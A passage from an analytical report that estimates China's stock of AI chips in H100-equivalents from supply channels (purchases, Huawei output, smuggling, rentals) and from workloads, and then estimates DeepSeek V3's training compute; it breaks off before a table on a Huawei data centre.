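The figure for legal purchases is the most certain because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. Chinese customers bought almost 2 million chips from them, mostly weakened versions that Nvidia designed to comply with successive American export rules. Nvidia made the later versions only for China, but it sold the A100 worldwide before the first rules of October 2022. The A100 count is therefore the least certain part of the figure, because the analyst has to guess China's share.

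This channel could also grow quickly if American policy changed. ChinaTalk left out pending orders for the H200, a more powerful chip that the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China. Licences reportedly allow each customer to buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), a post in the newsletter The Substrate. If six customers bought their full allowance, the legal total would almost double.

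ChinaTalk estimated the total for chips made in China from company reports and Epoch AI's data. Huawei accounts for 77% of it, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the more powerful 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company sold about 470,000 chips, but they are much slower and add only 70,500 H100e. The figures for some smaller makers stop in mid-2025, so the total is slightly out of date.

Uncertainty about chip performance affects this estimate more than uncertainty about the number of chips. On paper, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.77 of an H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, the 650,000 chips would amount to 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000, and the total for Chinese-made chips would fall to about 795,000 H100e.

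### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, which had estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips that year, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumed that nearly all the chips were H100s or H200s and counted each as one H100e.

The estimate for 2025 comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each unknown, such as the number of chips in a typical shipment, a range of plausible values. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this 200,000 times. The middle result becomes the central estimate, and the spread of the results gives the range around it.

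The simulation first gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. Then American prosecutors accused people at Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of plotting to sell about $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk raised the simulation's minimum for smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000.

The charges revealed chips that were already in China but that analysts had not known about. An estimate that already allows for undiscovered smuggling should therefore rise by less than the full size of a newly discovered case. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the chips in the Supermicro case at about 141,000 H100e, so the increase of 72,000 is about half of that. This seems reasonable, but the estimate is not firm if a single indictment can raise it by 30%.

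Epoch AI made its own estimate in two ways. It first listed every public allegation that someone had diverted chips towards China in 2024 or 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of that. It then corrected the list for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody detected:

**smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

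If half of the alleged chips arrived and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000 H100e. Epoch AI, which adjusted each case separately, got a median of 530,000. The detection rate affects the answer most, and there is very little evidence for it. Epoch AI chose its median of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. With the rest of the example unchanged, the total would be 1.4 million at a detection rate of 10% and 176,000 at 80%.

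The second method starts from the sellers inside China. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024, and each might sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI put the number of sellers between 38 and 150. The geometric means of Epoch AI's range and the sales range are 75 sellers and about 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thought about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, so the total for 2024 would be about 144,000. For both years together, its full version of this method gave 700,000 H100e.

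Epoch AI's combined estimate for smuggled chips was 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is 46% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000, but the number of chips differs by only 23%. The rest of the gap comes from the mix of chips, because Epoch AI thought that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, which includes the B200, and one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The two estimates are not independent, because both built on the CNAS work. Substituting Epoch AI's figure would raise ChinaTalk's total for China from 2.8 million to about 3.0 million H100e.

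### Rented chips

Chinese companies may legally rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent the use of 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100e, so about 27 such deals would be needed to reach ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000.

ChinaTalk started from known or reported projects and gave each a range. The largest uncertainty was over a cluster of chips in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk then added ranges for other American, European and Asian data centres, and multiplied the total to allow for unreported rentals. That multiplier is largely a guess. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

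King calculated an upper and a lower limit instead. For the upper limit, she started with the chips sold worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. She then subtracted the chips that cloud providers had set aside for leading American AI developers, which left 11 million. After looking more closely at the buyers not named in Epoch AI's data, she concluded that about 9 million were available to rent. Her lower limit, based on press reports of actual deals, was 670,000.

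The upper limit is 13 times the lower one. It would be correct only if Chinese companies rented every available chip in the world, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit. But the lower limit excludes any deal that journalists did not discover.

Whether to include rented chips depends on what the total is meant to measure. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been using them for this in Southeast Asia, so they do add to what Chinese developers can do now. Access to them is less secure than access to chips in China, because the provider or the US government could cut it off. Leaving them out reduces ChinaTalk's total to about 1.8 million H100e.

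An official Chinese figure offers a rough check on that smaller total. According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article, a government speech put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That is about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's count, if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast.

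### How wide the range should be

The range of 1.8 to 4.8 million almost exactly matches the sum of the four low figures and the sum of the four high figures. That range would be right only if the estimates for all four channels were too low or too high together. If their errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

The errors are probably not fully independent, because the same analyst chose the allowances for undiscovered smuggling and undiscovered rentals. The count also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. A chip that someone imported into Malaysia and later smuggled into China could appear twice, once as rented and once as smuggled. ChinaTalk claims to be confident only of the order of magnitude. It separately estimated the number of chips from the work that Chinese models do, and also got about 2.8 million.

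### Projecting Huawei's output

Huawei's output, like the size of the Soviet missile force, depends on the scarcest input. A 910C contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data:

**910Cs possible = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)**

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how Chinese companies stockpiled logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. Chinese companies also acquired about 13 million HBM stacks, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement of American restrictions in December 2024 and their enforcement. The 13 million stacks were enough for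 about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

Epoch AI estimated how much of that memory remained at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. Huawei had since made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. If a fifth of chips failed in assembly, this production used 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

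Epoch AI then added the other sources of memory to estimate production in 2026. The last column of the table applies the paper speed of each chip:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
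| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's. With the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the share would be 6%.

The row for smuggled memory is the weakest, and Epoch AI calls it speculative. Epoch AI looked at two Samsung distributors that allegedly supply smugglers, treated any unusual rise in their revenue as smuggling, and divided that rise by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. But if the row were wrong by a factor of three, total output would change by only about a tenth.

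Patel and colleagues had expected much lower output for 2026. In September 2025 they predicted that the foreign memory would run out by the end of that year and that Chinese factories would make only about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million chips without more foreign memory, but calculated that it could make more than 5 million with unlimited memory, because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could supply enough logic dies. An analyst who looked only at SMIC would have overestimated production many times over.

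Patel and colleagues agree closely with Epoch AI about Chinese HBM, which supports 240,000 chips in Epoch's model. The forecasts differ mainly because the stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected and because Huawei found a way to use slower memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model processes a request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer. A rival can ease a limit on production by changing what it builds, just as a simpler launch pad would have let the Soviets deploy missiles sooner.

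The H100e total makes this substitution look better than it is, because it counts the 950PR and the 950DT equally. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, but the 950PR's memory delivers data only 40% as fast. Half of the chips in the model are 950PRs.

For later years, Epoch AI projects what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It estimates about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei would have from Chinese suppliers, and gets 2.7 times as much computing speed from each gigabyte. By 2028 the gap in memory falls to 11 times, while the gap in speed per gigabyte grows to nine times. If that is right, memory will gradually stop being the main constraint, and a forecast based only on memory production would overestimate how fast Huawei is catching up.

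### The disputed figures for 2025

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip production differ by a factor of four. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year.

| Source | Chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
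|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | "Production capacity" |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | Planned production |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Chips produced |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Finished chips, including those with TSMC dies |

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up dies, finished chips and years. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But in their article, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 finished chips for 2025, and their similar figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is the number of chips that Chinese memory could support in 2026.

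The Commerce Department's figure is harder to interpret. Colaco quotes Kessler saying that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". If Kessler meant chips with logic dies from Chinese factories, he and Epoch AI could both be right. Huawei might have made 200,000 chips with those dies and another 600,000 with dies from its TSMC stockpile, which was large enough to supply them. A teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which supports this reading.

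But Kessler did not draw that distinction in the reported testimony, and he expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, which suggests he meant finished products. Patel and colleagues also thought SMIC could make far more than 200,000 chips' worth of dies, and called the official number significantly off the mark. So they probably disagree with Kessler about Chinese factories, in addition to any difference in definition.

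About 800,000 is the better-supported figure for finished chips. Kessler was forecasting in the middle of the year, while Epoch AI was looking back in 2026 and could compare its estimate with the known stockpiles. The agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Epoch AI takes important memory figures from SemiAnalysis. The count for 2024 is also in doubt. Epoch AI's earlier article *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gave a reported figure of 200,000 910Bs, whereas Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascends.

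The dispute over Huawei's production affects the estimate of China's total supply less than the uncertainty about rented chips does. If Huawei had finished only 200,000 910Cs in 2025, instead of the 805,000 chips in the SemiAnalysis count, ChinaTalk's total would fall by about 400,000 H100e, from 2.8 million to 2.4 million.

### Signs from autumn 2026

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" built from 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If the claim is true and each super-node is the standard 384-chip system, customers had deployed at least 384,000 910Cs. That is a useful minimum, but it includes chips from 2026 as well as 2025, so it cannot settle the argument about 2025.

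Huawei also brought forward its next training chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, but an earlier launch is not evidence of higher output. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the company admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. In October, Huawei claimed that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China but gave no sales figures, according to the Vietnamese news report *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* (Kiến Thức).

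All of this fits a shortage of memory, but it does not show how many chips Huawei is making, since a company can sell out at 500,000 chips a year or at 2 million. Large orders are more informative. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If DeepSeek received all of them by the end of the year, and two or three other customers each received as many, Epoch AI's estimate for that chip would be too low.

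## Inferring AI chips from the work they must be doing

An analyst who cannot find all of a rival's chips can estimate their number from the work they do, just as one can estimate the number of aircraft flying from a bomber base by counting flights. The day after publishing its supply count, ChinaTalk published a demand-side estimate by a different writer, Nick Corvino. The two writers worked separately and compared their numbers only after finishing. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

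### From workloads to chips

Corvino divided the work into inference (running finished models for users) and training (making new ones). He estimated how many H100e would have to run day and night for each type of inference, and the total was 237,000.

The largest item, about 50,000 H100e, is for Chinese companies that use models in their own software. Corvino had little Chinese data on this, so he began with an OpenAI report. It listed about 200 customers that each used over a trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 that each used over 10 billion. Together they used at least 290 trillion tokens a year. He assumed that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, or about 7 billion a year, so these customers needed at least 41,000 H100e. He then added guesses for other American suppliers and estimated Chinese companies' use at 40% of the American total.

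Occasional chatbot users barely affect the result. Corvino estimated that 300 million of them, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e. He assigned 30,000 to systems that recommend videos and products, and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial systems. He trusts the 45,000 figure least. It makes up nearly a third of the inference total, and he could only guess the volume of work behind it.

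Training happens in bursts, so Corvino estimated a year's total in chip-hours. He scaled up from one training run that DeepSeek had disclosed, allowing for five large companies, ten smaller developers, five state and military bodies, and a good deal of experimentation. This came to 298 million H100e-hours. He assumed training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, so each provides 2,336 hours a year.

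| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference chips running continuously | Estimated from workloads | 237,000 |
| Inference chips deployed | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Training chips deployed | 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Chips needed for the work | Sum of the two rows above | about 558,000 |
| All chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55% is the share of deployed inference chips that are busy at a given moment. The others are idle because demand is low overnight, because they are kept free for surges in traffic, or because they are waiting for data from memory. The 20% is what Corvino calls whole-fleet utilisation, which also allows for chips that are in transit, in reserve or newly installed.

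### What the agreement proves

The estimated work accounts for only 558,000 H100e. Dividing by 20% adds the other 2.2 million, four-fifths of the total. Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. His method could therefore have matched almost any number in the supply count's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

An analyst can judge what such agreement is worth by asking whether the second method would have given a different answer if the first had been wrong. Suppose China really had 1.5 million H100e. Corvino would have found the same workloads, and he would have had no reason to divide by 37% instead of 20%. The two writers worked independently, so neither copied the other's total, but the 20% is still an assumption.

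Corvino acknowledged that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. The ChinaTalk supply article treated the match more optimistically, as a sign that the estimates were on the right track. A later ChinaTalk article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, gave the joint result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, a far narrower range than either method can support.

The two totals are not in quite the same unit. The supply count converts each chip by its arithmetic speed, while Corvino estimated how many H100s would be needed to do the work. H20s have slow arithmetic but fast memory, so China's many H20s could do several times as much inference as the supply count suggests.

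### What the 20% should divide

Corvino defined whole-fleet utilisation as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment. If so, he should have divided the number of chips running at a given moment by 20%, not the number deployed. His own inputs give 237,000 H100e for inference. Spreading 298 million training hours over the 8,760 hours in a year adds an average of 34,000, for a total of 271,000:

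**271,000 ÷ 0.20 = about 1.36 million H100e**

At 10% the result is 2.7 million, and at 30% it is 0.9 million. This calculation does not appear in ChinaTalk, but it follows from Corvino's figures and definition. The calculation gives half his total because he counted some idle time twice. Dividing by 55% already accounts for inference chips idle at night, and the four-month training year already accounts for chips waiting between runs. Yet he also cited training hardware sitting idle between runs as a reason for choosing a figure as low as 20%.

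He may have meant 20% as the share of chips that companies have put into service, since elsewhere in the article he described the last step as an allowance for chips in reserve, in transit, between runs or not yet fully online. Dividing 558,000 by 20% would then be correct, but only about 271,000 of the 2.8 million H100e would be running at any moment. That is just under 10%, which is below the bottom of his own range.

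It would also mean that four-fifths of China's chips were not yet in service. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), China's official AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. If a fleet grows steadily at that rate, four-fifths of its chips are less than 19 months old, so every chip would have to wait about 19 months before entering service. If chips waited six months instead, 60% of the fleet would be in service and the total would be only about 930,000 H100e.

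The supply count includes rented chips, and a count based on work should too, because it covers whatever chips did the work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) likewise distinguishes the computing power that developers use from what they own. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, nearly twice the 558,000 that Corvino estimated they needed for all their work. Companies have little reason to rent chips and leave half of them unused, so either they do much more work than he found, or they rent far fewer chips than the supply count suggests.

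### Are most of the chips idle?

Many Chinese chips stood idle at one time. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* explains that many companies that rushed to train large models in 2023 had given up by 2024, before inference had grown enough to use their chips. The surplus was expected to last until mid-2025. In 2026, ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* still reported idle data centres in a programme to move computing to western China.

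But Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a tour of leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that a shortage of computing power was holding them back. Both accounts can be true. A remote data centre full of weak chips can struggle to find customers while developers elsewhere compete for better ones. A fleet-wide average is therefore a poor guide to the chips that matter most for training.

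Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that the Chinese government put the overall utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%, much higher than 20%. If that were the share of AI chips in service, Corvino's 558,000 would imply a total of only about 780,000 H100e. The official rate is a reason to doubt the 20% but not a good replacement for it, because it covers computing facilities of every kind and may measure the capacity that customers have reserved rather than the time that chips spend calculating.

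Token counts can be used to test the workload estimate. *China's daily AI token usage surges past 140 trillion* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports an official count of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out that, at Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, 140 trillion tokens a day would imply 7.3 million H100e. That is 31 times Corvino's total for all inference.

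The rate must be too low for most of these tokens. By June the official count had passed 500 trillion a day, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Processing that many at the same rate would require 26 million H100e, but only about 20 million existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Corvino's own estimate for occasional chatbot users implies a rate of 12.5 million tokens an hour, about 16 times as high.

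Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supports a much faster rate still. It estimates how fast Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, would run on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with the results adjusted to match real tests. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, each rack would generate about 400,000 output tokens a second. If input tokens are counted too and each chip is treated as 2.5 H100e, that is about 72 million tokens an hour per H100e. At this rate, processing 140 trillion tokens a day would need only about 81,000 H100e.

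Chinese companies rely heavily on weaker chips, so their real rate is probably lower. Still, the same official count can imply anything from 81,000 to 7.3 million H100e, depending on the assumed speed. Corvino's 237,000 H100e could process fewer than 5 trillion tokens a day at the rate he used for companies. He probably assumed far too few tokens, which would make his estimate too low, and far too little work from each chip, which would make it too high. There is no evidence that these errors cancel exactly, so 558,000 is not a secure minimum.

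### Combining the two estimates

An analyst with two independent estimates of the same quantity can average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. For chip counts, averaging the logarithms works better. The errors come mostly from multiplying and dividing uncertain numbers, so an estimate is about as likely to be double the true count as half of it.

1. Take the natural logarithm of each central estimate.
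2. Turn each 90% range into a standard deviation, σ = ln(high ÷ low)/3.29. The 3.29 is the width of a 90% range in standard deviations if the errors follow a bell curve.
3. Give each estimate a weight of 1/σ².
4. Take the weighted average of the logarithms and convert it back.

The supply count of 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, has a standard deviation of 0.298 on a log scale and a weight of 11.3. If the corrected demand count of 1.36 million has a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million, its standard deviation is 0.334 and its weight is 9.0. The logarithms of the two counts, in millions, are 1.03 and 0.31. Their weighted average is 0.71, which gives a combined estimate of about 2.0 million.

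But the range of 0.9 to 2.7 million allows only for uncertainty about the 20%, and treats the workloads as known. Given the trouble with tokens, it is more realistic to suppose that the demand count could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. It then gets much less weight:

| Demand-side estimate (H100e) | Its 90% range | Its share of the weight | Combined estimate | Combined 90% range |
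|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 million | 0.9–2.7 million | 44% | 2.0 million | 1.4–2.9 million |
| 1.36 million | 0.34–5.4 million | 11% | 2.6 million | 1.6–4.1 million |
| 2.8 million (Corvino's total) | 1.9–5.6 million | 44% | 2.8 million | 1.9–4.0 million |

The middle row is the most defensible. In it, adding the demand count lowers the supply estimate slightly and hardly narrows its range. The last row shows how much the agreement between the two estimates would help if both were as good as their ranges imply. Even then, China could have anywhere from 1.9 to 4.0 million H100e. All three combined ranges would be too narrow if the two writers shared a mistaken belief, for instance about how quickly Chinese companies put new chips to work.

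### Projecting demand to the end of 2026

Corvino also calculated how many chips China would need by the end of 2026 if inference grew to two, five or ten times its current level. He kept training constant and again divided by 20%. The results were about 5, 11 and 22 million H100e.

These projections start from current work, but as forecasts they would be requirements-based and would come true only if China obtained that many chips. Corvino did not expect the highest one to come true, since it would give China as many chips as the whole world had at the time. The middle one was also ambitious, because China's fleet would have had to quadruple within a year, while Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the world's growth at about 3.3 times a year.

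Demand grew faster than in the middle scenario. China's daily token use rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to more than 500 trillion in June 2026, a fivefold increase in half the time. Official computing capacity rose much more slowly, from 1,590 EFLOPS to 2,185 over the same six months. It reached 2,592 at the end of September, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. If it keeps growing at the third quarter's pace, it will end the year at about 3,000 EFLOPS, or 1.9 times its level a year earlier. The research firm IDC and the manufacturer Inspur projected similar growth of 88%, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

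A projection based on production gives a similar result. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If that comes to about 0.9 million H100e, adding it to ChinaTalk's supply count gives 3.7 million, before any new imports, smuggling or rentals. With those, China could plausibly reach 5 million, but to reach 11 million it would need about 7 million from them, roughly eight times the output assumed for Huawei. Rentals are unlikely to fill the gap in time, since ServerNews reports an estimate of about 1 million H100e rented abroad in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

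China Daily reports that the Chinese government wants 9,800 EFLOPS of domestic computing capacity by the end of 2030. That is about 9.9 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 5 million if it refers to 8-bit. Corvino's middle scenario for 2026 is above this 2030 target, though his figure also includes chips abroad. China could exceed the target, which requires growth of only 37% a year, because its capacity has recently been growing several times faster.

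The scenarios assumed that twice as many tokens would need twice as many chips. In the first half of 2026, the number of tokens for each unit of official capacity rose about 3.6 times. Most of the growth came from heavier use, as the number of generative AI users rose only from 602 million to just over 700 million, according to Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, reread the same text many times. A model can store and reuse most of its earlier calculations on that text, so rereading adds many tokens to the count but comparatively little work.

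Newer chips also handle this kind of work better than their arithmetic speed suggests. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for most of the difference. Chinese companies have limited access to them, so the effect in China was probably smaller.

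The growth could also have come from putting idle chips to use. If 20% of the chips were in use in December and 73% in June, China could have processed five times as many tokens without any improvement in chips or software. An analyst cannot tell from the token count alone which explanation is right, and would need records from a sample of Chinese data centres showing how many hours their chips ran and how many tokens they processed.

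A shortage makes the demand-side method even harder. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that world demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3.4-fold. It expected prices for the best models to rise and many users to move to smaller ones. Another reader of the ChinaTalk article reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had raised the price of its newest model by 58%. Customers who are priced out leave no work for an analyst to observe. In a shortage, the observed work therefore reflects how many chips a rival has, and an analyst can learn little from it about how many more the rival would use if it could get them.

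## From chips to training runs and model capability

The number of chips in a country limits the total amount of AI work it can do. To forecast how good a rival's best model will be, an analyst must also estimate how much computing can go into a single training run and how well that amount predicts what the model can do.

### One training run, estimated twice

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate its training compute in two ways. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

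The first way is to count the operations from the model's design and its data, which is the method that Epoch AI's *Estimation* prefers. A model learns by reading text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six:

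**training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, so only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would overestimate this by a factor of 18.

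The second way starts from the hardware:

**training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second per chip, the chips could have performed at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The first estimate therefore implies a utilisation of 33%.

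That is plausible. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a measured utilisation of 39%, or 44% if the count includes some attention operations that the model doesn't strictly need. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, and the simple formula leaves it out. Including the necessary part raises the compute estimate to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The paper also reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed the main run would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which leaves about 0.12 million of the total for later stages. All these figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows that its account is consistent but does not independently confirm it.

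Without a token count, an analyst has to guess the utilisation. An early estimate in *artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, was based on the same chip-hours and an assumed 40% of an 8-bit peak of 1,400 trillion operations a second. It came to 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70% above the count from parameters and tokens. A utilisation of 40% is reasonable for the 16-bit peak but was too high for the 8-bit one.

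### What the disclosed figure omits

The V3 training run cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Many people took this as the cost of the model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) compares that to quoting one line from a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. The figure leaves out salaries, data, the purchase of the chips and earlier experiments. One of V3's main innovations took a team several months to develop. The figure also leaves out the compute DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1, its first well-known reasoning model. The company's January 2025 paper on R1 did not report that amount.

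According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the total computing used to develop a model. If it was a fifth for V3, the whole programme took about 14 million chip-hours, and 2,048 H800s could supply that in a little over nine months. The disclosed hours are therefore consistent with DeepSeek having had either 2,000 chips or 50,000.

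The published chip figures differ so much partly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | Chips DeepSeek used for the main V3 run |
| 10,000 A100s | Chips the hedge fund High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, bought in 2021 |
| About 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips | Estimate of what DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use in January 2025 |
| About 16,000 Huawei chips | DeepSeek's allocation, according to a leaked transcript of July 2026 |

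Patel and colleagues estimate 50,000 chips but warn that this does not mean 50,000 H100s. The total includes about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed. If the other 30,000 are H20s, at 15% of that speed, the total is only about 24,500 H100e. The two companies also use the chips for trading and keep them in several places. Patel and colleagues refer readers to their commercial model for details, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

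The Huawei figure comes from a four-hour question session with investors. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told them that the 16,000 chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for answering users, but estimates that training takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's newest. For training, the allocation would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips. The transcript is unverified. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests the meeting took place but does not confirm the numbers. DeepSeek also appears to keep Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, so 16,000 is not an estimate of its total chips.

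### A much larger run in one place

An analyst can also start from a training run that a rival might want to carry out and calculate the chips it would need. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 150 times as much as V3. The number of chips for such a run is:

**chips needed = training compute ÷ (seconds × peak speed × utilisation)**

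To finish in ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds), the run needs about 185,000 H100e, assuming each sustains 35% of an H100's 16-bit peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is less than 7% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use. But one developer would need all 185,000 at the same time, with fast connections between them, and in ChinaTalk's other estimate, only 128,000 go to training across the whole country.

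A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of what is available at one site. The table uses capacities from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and assumes that every chip there works on the same run at 35% utilisation:

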